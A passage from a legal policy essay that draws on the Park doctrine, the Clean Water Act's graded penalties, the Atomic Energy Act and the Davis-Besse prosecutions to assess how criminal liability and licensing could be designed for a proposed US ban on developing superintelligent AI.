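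Congress would therefore need to create a separate offence for officers, based on a violation that an attentive manager could notice. Managers can detect rats by their droppings and salmonella through laboratory tests. They can also detect an unlicensed training run above a fixed number of operations by checking its size and whether it has a licence before it starts. But a system's ability to automate AI research may become clear only after training. A manager could not always prevent a violation based on that ability, but could correct it promptly by shutting the system down and deleting the weights.

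### Could it support a felony?

The food and drug law already contains a felony of this kind, for repeat offenders, but courts have disagreed about how far Congress can go in creating such felonies. The defendant in *United States v. Wulff* (1985) had sold a necklace made from the talons of protected birds. An appeals court held that due process did not allow a felony conviction without proof of a guilty mind, even though the maximum sentence was only two years. Another appeals court upheld the same felony the next year, and Congress ended the dispute by adding the word "knowingly" to the bird offense.

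A prison term of up to a year for an officer who failed to prevent an unlicensed training run would probably survive a constitutional challenge, at least if the jury had to find negligence. A longer term would be possible too. Gruender considered it clear that the law allows imprisonment for negligence, and federal involuntary manslaughter, which covers gross negligence, carries up to eight years. But a 20-year term for *Park* liability, with no fault required, would go far beyond anything the courts have approved.

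In upholding the three-month sentences, Murphy noted that the record showed no additional civil sanctions. If an AI statute also barred convicted officers from the industry, as the health department barred the Purdue executives from federal programmes, defendants would have a stronger argument that the penalty was not "relatively small" and did grave damage to their reputations.

### Why the chief executive is more exposed than the engineer

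*Park* liability depends on authority, and very few people have authority over a large training run. A chief executive can cancel it, and a head of research can usually refuse to start it or order it to stop. An engineer who maintains the data pipeline can do none of these things. A safety adviser who can object but not veto the run is in much the same position, although some advisers have more influence in practice than their job descriptions suggest. Burger said that more than one person in a company may be responsible, so a prosecutor could charge both the chief executive and the head of research.

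A head of research whom the chief executive had overruled might raise the impossibility defence. It would be stronger if they had tried to stop the training run, for example by refusing to sign the order for computing time, than if they had complained once and then carried on managing the project.

The *Park* doctrine extends guilt to people who did not take part in an offence, but an engineer who launches a forbidden run has committed the act personally. If the offence imposed strict liability, the engineer could be guilty without the doctrine. The appeals court that decided *DeCoster* had applied strict liability to a direct participant under the food and drug law earlier that year. To protect junior staff, a statute would have to require knowledge or recklessness for those who carry out a run, and apply the weaker standard only to those with authority over it.

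Drafters should also define authority carefully. An AI company might sensibly let any engineer pause a training run that looked dangerous, as some factories let any worker halt the production line. If that power made every engineer a responsible officer, companies would have a reason to take it away. *Park* requires responsibility as well as authority, which should protect most engineers. But a statute could settle the matter by requiring each developer to register, for every large run, a named officer with the power to stop it and a legal duty to use that power with reasonable care.

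## Graded penalties in the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 already expressly covers responsible corporate officers and ties the maximum sentence to the offender's mental state. The Act forbids discharging pollutants into protected waters without a permit or in breach of one. Under 33 U.S.C. § 1319(c), the maximum prison term is one year for a negligent violation, three years for a knowing one, and 15 years for a knowing one if the polluter also knew that it put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

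### The tiers

| Offence | First conviction | Later conviction for the same offence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | Up to 1 year; $2,500 to $25,000 a day | Up to 2 years; up to $50,000 a day |
| Knowing violation | Up to 3 years; $5,000 to $50,000 a day | Up to 6 years; up to $100,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | Up to 15 years; up to $250,000 for an individual or $1 million for an organisation | Up to 30 years; up to $500,000 or $2 million |
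| False statements, or tampering with monitoring equipment | Up to 2 years; up to $10,000 | Up to 4 years; up to $20,000 a day |

A second negligent violation is a felony because it carries up to two years in prison, even though the polluter was again only careless. The higher maximum penalties apply only after an earlier conviction under the same paragraph of the Act, so a company convicted of negligence is still a first offender if it later commits a knowing violation. The minimum fines apply only to first convictions.

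The daily fines are the same for individuals and companies. For a short violation, the general limits on federal fines are higher, so a court could fine a worker up to $100,000 for a one-day negligent spill and the company up to $200,000. The daily fines can exceed those limits when a violation goes on for a long time, and a knowing violation that lasts 60 days carries a fine of up to $3 million.

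Congress also set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, which requires no proof of fault. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $68,445 by 2025, while the criminal fines have not changed since 1987. The maximum daily civil penalty is now higher than the Act's maximum daily criminal fine for a first knowing violation.

The Act has no tier for recklessness. A plant manager who realises that a valve will probably fail and keeps pumping anyway has been negligent, but prosecutors must prove knowledge to get a felony conviction for a first violation. Under S. 5493, by contrast, recklessness is enough for criminal penalties.

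### Knowing endangerment

The 15-year offence covers putting people in danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Suppose a factory manager orders staff to pour solvent into the town sewer, in breach of the sewer's rules, knowing that a repair crew is in the tunnel below. The manager is guilty even if the crew climbs out unharmed.

The prosecution must prove that the manager knowingly committed the violation and knew at the time that it put another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury. Serious injuries include those that carry a substantial risk of unconsciousness, extreme pain or lasting disfigurement.

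An individual is responsible only for what they were actually aware of or believed. If the factory's safety officer knew about the crew and the manager did not, the jury may not treat the safety officer's knowledge as the manager's. It may still infer the manager's own knowledge from the circumstances, including any steps the manager took to avoid hearing about the danger. These limits protect only individuals, so prosecutors could still argue that a company knew what its employees collectively knew.

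A defendant also has a defence if the endangered person consented to a foreseeable hazard of their job. The same applies to medical treatment and scientific experiments that follow professionally approved methods, provided the person knew the risks. The defendant has to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities.

Courts have read the endangerment offence narrowly. In *United States v. Borowski* (1992), the owner of a company that made metal mirrors had employees tip nickel and acid solutions into sinks that drained to the public sewer. Workers suffered rashes, burns and nosebleeds. An appeals court reversed the endangerment convictions because the danger came from handling the chemicals before they reached the sewer, not from the discharge, which was the violation.

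The word "imminent" has also caused difficulty. In *United States v. Villegas* (1991), the co-owner of a blood-testing laboratory had hidden vials of infected blood by the Hudson River, and schoolchildren found some of them on Staten Island. The trial judge threw out the endangerment convictions because the evidence did not show that he knew serious injury was highly probable.

Attique Ahmad owned a petrol station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground tank. In *United States v. Ahmad*, Judge Jerry Smith (1996) recounts that a tank tester told Ahmad it would be dangerous and illegal to empty the tank himself. By her account, he asked what would happen if he didn't get caught. He rented a pump, and about 4,690 gallons of petrol went into the street and a manhole. Some reached the sewage works, and the fire department ordered two schools evacuated. Fire officials testified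 that an explosion could have killed or injured hundreds of people.

Ahmad said in his defence that he thought he was pumping out water. Someone who believed that could not have known that the liquid might explode. The jury convicted him of two knowing violations but could not agree on the endangerment charge.

### What "knowingly" covers

Ahmad appealed because the trial judge told the jury that, to convict him, it must find he knowingly discharged something, but did not make clear that he must also have known what it was. The Supreme Court had considered a similar question 25 years earlier, in the case of a chemical company that had allegedly shipped sulphuric acid and another acid without describing them as corrosive liquids on the shipping papers. The law in that case punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the labelling regulation.

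In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the prosecution had to prove the defendant knew what was in the shipment, but not that the defendant knew of the regulation. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that someone who honestly thought they were shipping distilled water would be innocent. But he presumed that anyone who knows they are handling dangerous materials also knows that those materials are regulated. He thought the Constitution might require more proof of knowledge for a crime involving pencils, dental floss or paper clips.

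Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that nobody can knowingly violate a regulation they have never heard of. He thought the decision would make little difference to professional shippers, who have to know the rules anyway, and would mainly hurt a person who sends one such package in a lifetime and trusts the carrier to label it.

In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1994), the Ninth Circuit extended Douglas's reasoning to the Clean Water Act. Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant near a popular beach in Honolulu. About 40 times, they had sludge pumped into the ocean, mostly at night and by a route that avoided the plant's sampling equipment. They admitted authorising this but argued that their permit allowed it as "essential maintenance".

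The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that the two men knew they were discharging the sludge. Misunderstanding the permit was no defence. The court relied partly on the history of the 1987 amendments, in which Congress had replaced "willfully" with "knowingly" and raised the penalties. Weitzenhoff received 21 months in prison and Mariani 33. The decision was controversial, and Carmichael reports in a note in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the court's judges voted only six to five against rehearing the case.

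Smith's court reversed Ahmad's convictions, holding that a defendant must know the facts behind every element of the offence, except those that only establish federal jurisdiction. Ahmad was therefore guilty only if he knew he was discharging a pollutant. Smith distinguished *Weitzenhoff* because that case concerned a mistake about the law, whereas mistaking petrol for water is a mistake of fact.

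On that reading, the two decisions are mostly compatible, but they still differ on whether these felonies are public welfare offences. The Ninth Circuit thought they were because sewage endangers public health, while Smith thought they were not because they carry years in federal prison. The decisions may also differ on permits. Smith relied on an earlier hazardous-waste case that required proof that the defendant knew they had no permit, so a polluter who wrongly believed they had one might have a defence in Texas but not in Hawaii. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Ruan* gives some support to Smith's approach, although it interpreted a different statute.

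The disagreement probably affects few prosecutions. As *Water Criminals* (2010) points out, the people most likely to face charges under the Act are those in the industry who know the permit system best. The same would be true of executives at a licensed AI company, who would struggle to persuade a jury that they had not read the licence. The disagreement would matter more to an engineer who had only been told by a manager that the company had a licence.

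### Officers who know and do nothing

The Act lets prosecutors criminally charge "any responsible corporate officer" but does not define the phrase. An appeals court first defined it for the Clean Water Act in a case against Thomas Iverson, the founder of CH2O, a chemical company in Washington State.

CH2O washed out used chemical drums, and the local sewer authority had repeatedly refused to accept the dirty water. In *United States v. Iverson*, Judge Susan Graber (1998) recounts that Iverson announced his "official" retirement a few months before the company began pouring this water into the sewer at a warehouse he had bought. He kept giving orders to employees and was sometimes close enough to see and smell the waste. He told some employees that he had a permit, and others that the company would get only a slap on the wrist.

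Iverson argued that an officer is responsible only if they actually control the polluting activity or have an express duty to oversee it. Graber held instead that "authority to exercise control" over the activity is enough, whether or not the officer uses it. Congress had kept the officer clause when it rewrote the penalties in 1987, and she presumed that it meant to adopt the *Park* test.

The jury still had to find that Iverson knew employees were discharging pollutants into the sewer, had the authority and capacity to prevent it, and failed to do so. Graber explained that the officer instruction only relieved the prosecution of proving that he had personally made or caused the discharges. Under that instruction, a chief executive with full authority who did not know about the discharges would not be guilty of a knowing violation, although *Park* does not require knowledge. Iverson received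 a year in custody and a $75,000 fine.

Courts have continued to use Graber's test. In *United States v. Caldwell*, the Ninth Circuit (2015) applied it to a man who argued that he was not liable for one discharge because his assistant had carried it out.

A defendant does not need a formal title either. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Olson, Cruden and colleagues defended the conviction of James Hong, who controlled a wastewater company and used an officer's powers without holding an office. His 13 negligent violations were all misdemeanors, but the judge sentenced him to three years in prison by making some of the terms run one after another. The appeals court asked whether Hong's relationship to the company made it appropriate to punish him for failing to prevent the violations, which leaves some doubt about whether an officer must have been personally negligent.

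### Prison for ordinary negligence

Edward Hanousek was in charge of the track on a railway in Alaska. In 1994 he supervised a project to quarry rock beside the line, where an oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the rails. Before he took over, contractors had taken the usual precaution of covering the pipeline with railway sleepers, sand and gravel, for about 300 feet. After he took over, nobody covered any more of it, except where a movable work platform stood. One evening, while Hanousek was at home, a contractor's digger hit an unprotected stretch as its driver cleared fallen rocks from the track. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil leaked into the Skagway River.

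In *United States v. Hanousek*, the defendant wanted the jury to decide whether his conduct had been a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is the Model Penal Code's definition of negligence. The trial judge instead told the jury that any failure to use reasonable care was enough. Judge David Thompson (1999) approved that instruction on appeal. He reasoned that Congress knew how to require gross negligence, because it had done so for some increased civil penalties under the same Act. A person can therefore go to prison for a lapse that is not serious enough to trigger those civil penalties.

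Hanousek was sentenced to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. Thompson stressed that the conviction rested on Hanousek's own negligence, not the digger driver's. The jury acquitted Paul Taylor, an officer of both the railway and the pipeline company, of the same offence but convicted him of making false statements.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Hanousek's appeal. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented in *Hanousek v. United States* (2000). He took no position on whether the conviction was constitutional, but he thought Thompson's court was wrong to treat the Act as public welfare legislation. The Act covers people who do ordinary industrial work with standard equipment, and Thomas was reluctant to expose "countless numbers of construction workers and contractors" to greater criminal liability. He argued that if heavy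 regulation and some risk were enough, the public welfare doctrine would cover almost any criminal statute that applies to industry.

Thomas's objection would be weaker against a ban on frontier AI because a cluster of 10,000 specialised chips, unlike a digger, is not ordinary equipment, though the objection would be stronger if prosecutors charged an electrician at the data centre.

Other appeals courts have agreed with Thompson about negligence. In *United States v. Ortiz*, Judge Carlos Lucero (2005) held that a man could be guilty of negligently polluting the Colorado River without knowing that his waste would reach it. *Mens Rea in the CWA* (Andrews, 2016) counted at least three federal appeals courts that had accepted ordinary negligence as enough for a conviction.

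### The Freedom Industries spill

The Act's lowest tier can lead to very light sentences after a very large spill. In January 2014, a coal-cleaning chemical leaked from a Freedom Industries tank in Charleston, West Virginia, into the Elk River just upstream of a water company's intake. About 300,000 people had to stop using their tap water for up to ten days, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Former Freedom Industries Executive Gary Southern Sentenced to a Month in Jail*.

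Prosecutors convicted six people connected with the company, all through guilty pleas.

| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Southern | President at the time of the spill | One month in prison; $20,000 fine |
| Dennis Farrell | Former president and owner | 30 days in prison; $20,000 fine |
| William Tis | Former owner | Probation |
| Charles Herzing | Former owner | Probation |
| Michael Burdette | Plant manager | Probation |
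| Robert Reynolds | Environmental consultant | Three years' probation; $10,000 fine |

Farrell had admitted that the site lacked the pollution prevention plan its permit required, according to the Justice Department's *Former Freedom owner headed to prison for role in chemical spill*. Reynolds and Burdette pleaded guilty to negligent discharge. Tis and Herzing were convicted under the Refuse Act, an older law against dumping in rivers. Their offence carried a mandatory minimum of 30 days, according to the Justice Department's *Final Freedom Industries defendants plead guilty* (2015), but both avoided prison.

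Under the Clean Water Act, a first negligent violation carries at most one year in prison, regardless of how many people lose their water supply. To get a longer sentence for a single discharge, prosecutors would have had to prove that an executive knew about it. Executives have served years in prison when prosecutors could prove deliberate deceit, as in the Volkswagen emissions case. Freedom Industries filed for bankruptcy eight days after the spill, and the judge called its $900,000 fine symbolic.

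Most polluters never face a criminal charge. In fiscal year 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency reported concluding 1,851 civil cases and charging 121 criminal defendants under all the laws it enforces.

### Tiers in an AI ban

The British draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for both reckless and intentional development of superintelligence. A law modelled on the Clean Water Act might instead set a maximum of one year for a manager who carelessly let a training run exceed its licence, and several years for one who did so knowingly. It would keep the longest sentences for people who also knew they were endangering lives.

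Tiers also give juries an alternative to acquittal. In Ahmad's case, Smith held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider the lesser offence of negligent discharge. If a jury believed an AI executive had been careless but doubted that the executive knew the run was illegal, it could convict on the lesser charge.

An endangerment offence would be harder to copy because of the word "imminent". Under the approach in *Villegas*, a developer's belief that a system has a one-in-twenty chance of causing mass deaths within five years would not be enough. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures show that they took the general risk seriously, but not that they knew a particular training run put anyone in imminent danger. A drafter could replace "imminent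 danger" with "a substantial risk of death" and keep the rule that individuals are responsible only for what they actually knew or believed. The offence would then be close to recklessness, which is an argument for a maximum sentence below 15 years.

An AI ban could adopt the officer clause almost unchanged. Graber's test would cover a founder who had given up the title of chief executive but still decided what the company trained. For the negligence tier, Congress should add that officers are guilty only if they were negligent themselves, which would remove the doubt that Hong's case left.

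### Measuring a discharge and a capability

The tiers work for water partly because inspectors can measure a discharge when it happens. The Honolulu plant's permit limited suspended solids to an average of 976 pounds a day over 30 days. The Act lets regulators require a plant to install monitoring equipment, take samples and keep records, and it lets inspectors enter the plant and take their own samples. A limit on computing power could work similarly, with meters in data centres and a penalty for tampering with them.

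A model's capability is often much harder to measure. A test shows only what the model did with the prompts and tools the testers tried, and the model may later do far more when users give it better tools. There may be no clear date on which the model became capable of automating AI research, so a court could not easily work out a daily fine.

An engineer who mistakenly believes that a model cannot automate research is in the position Ahmad claimed to be in when he said he thought the petrol was water. The smell of petrol could have warned Ahmad, but an engineer may have no comparable warning before running the right test. Under Smith's approach, the engineer would not be guilty of a knowing violation, and would be guilty of a negligent one only if a careful developer would have tested the model better.

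For capabilities, Congress could therefore require specific tests at set points during training and punish developers who skip them or falsify the results. Inspectors could immediately check whether a test record was missing or altered, even if experts still disagreed about what the model could do.

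## Weapons and licensing offences in the Atomic Energy Act

Unlike the Clean Water Act, which mostly punishes pollution once it has reached the water, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 punishes people for developing a nuclear weapon even if nobody has used it. A ban on superintelligence would likewise punish people for building a system before anyone had used it. Anyone who knowingly helps to develop a nuclear weapon faces at least 25 years in prison. People who break the Atomic Energy Act's licensing rules for civilian reactors and nuclear material face a maximum of two or ten years, unless they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

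### Taking part in making an atomic weapon

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, possess, transfer, import, export or use one. The ban does not apply to the government's weapons programme. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device.

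A machinist who shapes metal parts for a customer's bomb, knowing what they are for, is guilty even without having heard of section 2122, because the offence requires knowledge rather than willfulness. If the machinist thinks the parts are for a museum model, however, he or she has not knowingly helped to develop a weapon.

Under section 2272(b) of Title 42, the sentence is between 25 years and life, with a fine of up to $2 million. The same minimum applies to attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors do not have to show that a weapon existed. The minimum rises to 30 years for an offender who uses a weapon, tries to use one, or has one and threatens to use it. If the offence causes a death, the sentence must be life.

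Defendants can still receive much shorter sentences. In 2010 prosecutors charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with conspiring to help develop an atomic weapon for Venezuela. He had been dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to other offences, including passing on restricted nuclear data, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

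Since 2004 the ban has applied inside and outside the United States. American courts can try an American who works on a bomb abroad, and a foreigner who helps or conspires with that person. They can also try offences that affect American commerce, or that target Americans abroad or US government property. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar clause to cover an American researcher who moved to a laboratory overseas.

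### Is 20 years a similar penalty?

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is wrong when compared with section 2272(b), which sets a minimum of 25 years for helping to develop a bomb.

The comparison does hold for section 832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. It covers anyone who willfully takes part in a "foreign terrorist power's" programme to build nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or who knowingly gives the programme material support. A foreign terrorist power is either a terrorist organisation that the US government has designated or a state that it lists as a sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran or North Korea. Section 832 would not apply to a company that built a bomb for itself.

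The sponsors' phrase "related to" is broad enough to cover section 832. But their bill targets companies that develop a forbidden system themselves, and section 2122 is the closest nuclear offence to that.

The two nuclear penalties are poorly matched. An engineer who willfully joined North Korea's bomb programme could face at most 20 years under section 832 and at least 25 under the atomic weapon offence. Both penalties come from a single Act of December 2004. When one part of the Act created section 832, the maximum for the atomic weapon offence was ten years unless the offender had a hostile purpose, so the drafters of section 832 may have thought they were choosing the harsher penalty. Another part of the Act then replaced the ten-year maximum with the 25-year minimum.

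Other nuclear offences are also a poor match for the sponsors' figure. Unlawful dealings in nuclear material carry up to 20 years in prison if nobody dies or is seriously injured, but the offence covers material rather than weapons. Developing a radiological weapon, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive waste, can bring a life sentence.

S. 5493 is harsher than the atomic weapon offence in one respect, because its penalties cover recklessness. Someone who suspected that a project was a bomb and carried on, without deliberately avoiding finding out, would not be guilty under section 2122. If Congress raised the AI penalty to match the nuclear one, it should also require knowledge. Even then, a 25-year minimum would suit AI badly, because it would apply equally to a junior programmer and the company's founder.

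### Breaking the licensing rules

The Atomic Energy Act prohibits anyone in the United States from building, owning or operating a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), except for some government work. It also restricts who may hold plutonium and enriched uranium. The main penalties are in sections 2272 and 2273 of Title 42.

| Offence | Mental state | Maximum prison term | Maximum with a hostile or foreign purpose |
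|---|---|---|---|
| Having or using a reactor without a licence, or breaking the main rules on plutonium and enriched uranium (section 2272(a)) | Willful | 10 years | Life |
| Breaking other parts of the Act, or certain regulations and orders (section 2273(a)) | Willful | 2 years | 20 years |
| Violations by people at firms that build reactors or supply their parts (section 2273(b)) | Knowing and willful | 2 years | No separate penalty |
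| Safety violations by people at certain Energy Department contractors (section 2273(c)) | Knowing and willful | 2 years; 5 for a later offence | No separate penalty |

All four offences require willfulness, so a reactor operator who honestly misread a licence condition would have a defence, though the company might still owe a civil penalty.

The heavier sentences in the last column apply if the offender intended to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". The foreign nation probably does not have to be an enemy, because the Supreme Court read similar words in the Espionage Act as covering friendly countries too in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Until 1969, an offender with either intent could face the death penalty for some of these crimes.

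An AI licensing law could likewise tie the sentence to the offender's purpose. An executive who knowingly exceeded a computing limit to beat a competitor might face two years in prison, and one who did it to give a foreign government a forbidden system might face 20. Prosecutors would have to prove the purpose, which is harder than proving the size of the training run, but if they failed, the executive could still be convicted of the basic offence.

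The Act's original fines are small. Section 2272(a) sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for an ordinary violation, although the general federal limit of $250,000 for an individual's felony now overrides it. Congress expressly exempted the staff of Energy Department contractors from the general limit, so their maximum fine for a first offence is $25,000.

### Directors, officers and suppliers

Congress added section 2273(b) in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It applies to any "individual director, officer, or employee" of a firm that builds a licensed reactor or supplies its components. The prosecution must prove that the person knowingly and willfully broke a rule or caused a breach, by an act or an omission. The violation must also have significantly impaired a basic component, or been capable of doing so if undetected. Basic components are the parts that keep the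 coolant in, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent and limit serious releases of radiation.

Suppose a factory manager knows that the welds on a coolant pipe have failed inspection and that the rules forbid shipping it, but ships it with a false certificate. The manager is guilty under section 2273(b) even if the customer finds the fault before installing the pipe. The section names officers but does not adopt the *Park* rule, so the factory's president would not be guilty merely for having had the authority to stop the shipment.

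The provision makes sure that people know about their liability by requiring firms to post its terms prominently at reactor construction sites and in component factories. Its fine of up to $25,000 for each day of violation also gives a manager who has already broken the law a reason to stop.

Section 5846 of Title 42, enacted in 1974, imposes a separate duty to report defects on directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities. An officer who obtains information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of rules relating to such hazards, must tell the NRC immediately, unless they know that it has already been adequately informed. An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report is subject to a civil penalty, but the section does not provide for prison.

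Officers can fulfil this duty only if staff tell them about defects, so the NRC's regulations require firms to evaluate possible defects, normally within 60 days, and to tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finding one that they must report. The NRC must then receive an initial notification within two days.

This would be a useful model for an AI law. The law could require testers who found a forbidden capability to tell a named executive within days, and require the executive to tell the regulator. A company that blocked such a report would be breaking the law even if prosecutors could not prove what the executive knew.

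### What the regulator heard about Davis-Besse

In 2001 the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company operated Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Control rods entered the reactor through 69 nozzles in its steel head, or lid. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through that steel if the water leaks.

In the appeal decision in *United States v. Geisen*, attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010), Judge Julia Smith Gibbons traces the case to early 2001, when a South Carolina plant similar to Davis-Besse found cracks running around some of its nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle blow out of the reactor head and release the coolant. In August the NRC asked high-risk plants to inspect all their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's managers wanted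 to wait until the refuelling shutdown in April 2002, because an earlier shutdown would be expensive.

They relied on inspections from the previous three refuelling shutdowns. Workers had pushed a camera through small holes at the edge of the head but could not see the top properly, and boric acid deposits hid more of it each time. The deposits might have come from leaking joints above the head, as the company maintained, or from cracked nozzles. At the trial, a prosecution expert went through the videos nozzle by nozzle.

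| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on video, according to the expert | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because the company's engineers calculated that a crack starting just after that year's inspection would take seven and a half years to become unsafe. If the inspection had missed many nozzles, a crack might have been growing for much longer.

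David Geisen, a manager in the plant's engineering department, told the NRC in a conference call on 3 October that workers had inspected the whole head and that deposits had blocked their view of only five or six nozzles. Later that month he wrote captions for photographs that the company sent to the NRC. In one, he wrote that workers had "verified" that a pile of boric acid was not active or wet, although there was no evidence that anyone had checked. In others, he called the pictures representative, although they did not show the largest deposits. In November he showed NRC staff extracts from the videos, and one staff member later testified that Geisen had skipped the worst parts.

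NRC officials eventually agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. According to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006), senior officials overrode a staff recommendation to shut it down immediately. After the plant shut down, workers found a football-sized hole in the head by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved during the work. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a lining about a third of an inch thick.

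### Who paid and who was convicted

In January 2006 the company avoided a criminal conviction by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors agree to drop a case if the company meets certain conditions. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements on its behalf. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) explains that the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. About $23.7 million was a fine, and the other $4.3 million paid for community projects, including a wetlands restoration. The company had already paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million.

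The hole cost the company about $605 million, more than 20 times the $28 million. The money went to a new head, other work and replacement electricity during the two-year shutdown.

Prosecutors charged Geisen, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko and an outside consultant, Rodney Cook, under the general federal law against lying to the government. That offence carries up to five years in prison, while willfully breaking an NRC regulation normally carries up to two. Section 2273(b) did not apply because the company was operating a reactor, not building one or supplying parts.

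| Defendant | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Convicted on three of five counts, 2007 | Four months' home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours' community service and a $7,500 fine |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Convicted on three counts, 2008 | Three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |
| Rodney Cook | Acquitted, 2007 | None |

Both sentences also restricted work in the nuclear industry. Geisen could not work for any NRC licensee during his probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko needed his probation officer's approval for any nuclear job until February 2012, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) reported.

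The jury convicted neither man of endangering the public or letting the reactor corrode. To prove that the men had knowingly run a dangerous reactor, prosecutors would have needed evidence that they knew about the hole, and there was no indication in the case that anyone did before the shutdown. The false statements were much easier to prove because prosecutors could compare the letters, slides and captions containing them with the videos.

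That approach can put most of the blame on the people who prepare the documents. In 2000 Siemaszko formally asked that the plant not restart until workers had removed the deposits. Geisen lifted the hold, writing that workers would clean the head before the restart, but they never finished. Siemaszko said that managers had rejected his requests for more cleaning. The company replied that he should have caught the damage, according to Claims Journal (2008), and his lawyer warned that the prosecution would make nuclear workers less willing to raise concerns. His earlier request does not excuse the false figures he later supplied, but it weakens the case for blaming him for the whole affair.

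No senior executive faced charges. U.S. Attorney Greg White said there was not enough evidence to indict anyone higher up. Four employees who testified for the prosecution, including Geisen's supervisor, had negotiated to avoid charges. Under a rule like *Park*, prosecutors could have asked whether executives had the authority to order a proper inspection, without having to prove that the executives knew the letters were false.

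### Geisen's appeal

Geisen admitted that the statements were false but denied knowing this when he made them. The prosecution had to prove that he knew they were false and intended to deceive. The trial judge told the jury that it could also convict if he had deliberately ignored a high probability that the statements were false, but that carelessness or foolishness was not enough.

The appeals court upheld the convictions in July 2010. Gibbons found enough evidence of actual knowledge, including the hold Geisen had lifted, a colleague's emails about the deposits, and an investigator's testimony that Geisen had admitted watching the videos in August 2001. She also found enough evidence of deliberate ignorance, because he had written the captions and vouched for the inspections without checking with the people who carried them out.

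Her second ground looks weaker since *Global-Tech*, decided the following year, which requires that a defendant take deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact. Writing a caption from memory without asking anyone could be such a step or ordinary carelessness. The trial judge had called the case a close one.

Judge Gilbert Merritt accepted that there was enough evidence to convict but wanted a new trial. The jury had heard that four prosecution witnesses had made deals, but not that Geisen had turned down the same deal. Merritt thought jurors might have taken the refusal as a sign that Geisen believed he was innocent if they had known about it. He also thought their not knowing might have led them to assume, wrongly, that prosecutors considered Geisen guiltier than the four witnesses.

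Geisen did better against the NRC, which had separately barred him from the industry for five years. The agency's own licensing board ruled in his favour, and its commissioners upheld that ruling about six weeks after he lost his criminal appeal. The board had heard the evidence itself, and the NRC's misconduct rule required actual knowledge, whereas the jury might have relied on deliberate ignorance. The commissioners then ordered a review of the "degree of knowledge" needed for such cases (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*). An AI law with both criminal penalties and industry bans should define knowledge the same way for each, or a regulator could fail to ban someone who had already been convicted for the same conduct.

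### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The atomic weapon offence is a good precedent for punishing people when they build something dangerous, before they use it. It is a weaker precedent for a total ban, because it lets the government build the weapons it forbids everyone else to have, whereas Sanders and Casar want to stop anyone in the world from developing superintelligence.

The biggest difference from AI is that a laboratory can identify nuclear material by measuring it and give the result to a court. Federal law defines the material by what it contains, such as plutonium, or uranium with more of certain isotopes than natural uranium has. Nuclear material also has both civilian and military uses, but fuel for most reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. No similar measurement separates a harmless AI model from a dangerous one.

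Computing power is the nearest substitute for fissile material, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes less protective over time. The amount of uranium needed for a given bomb design does not fall. Model weights are also easier to steal unnoticed, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas missing plutonium shows up in an inventory.

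Nuclear licensing also depends on facilities that are large, expensive and few. The United States had 104 operating reactors at the time of the Davis-Besse settlement, and the NRC keeps inspectors at each plant. A regulator could license the largest data centres in much the same way, but it would also have to license the developer and the training run, because a company can split a run between several sites or move a finished model to a smaller data centre.

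At Davis-Besse, the NRC knew where the reactor was and what to look for, yet it still relied on the company's account of its own inspections. An AI regulator would depend even more on a developer's tests, since it could not tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. It should therefore be able to demand the full test records, which would reveal anything a summary left out. The law should also punish false reports at least as severely as licence breaches, so that a developer has nothing to gain by lying about a violation.

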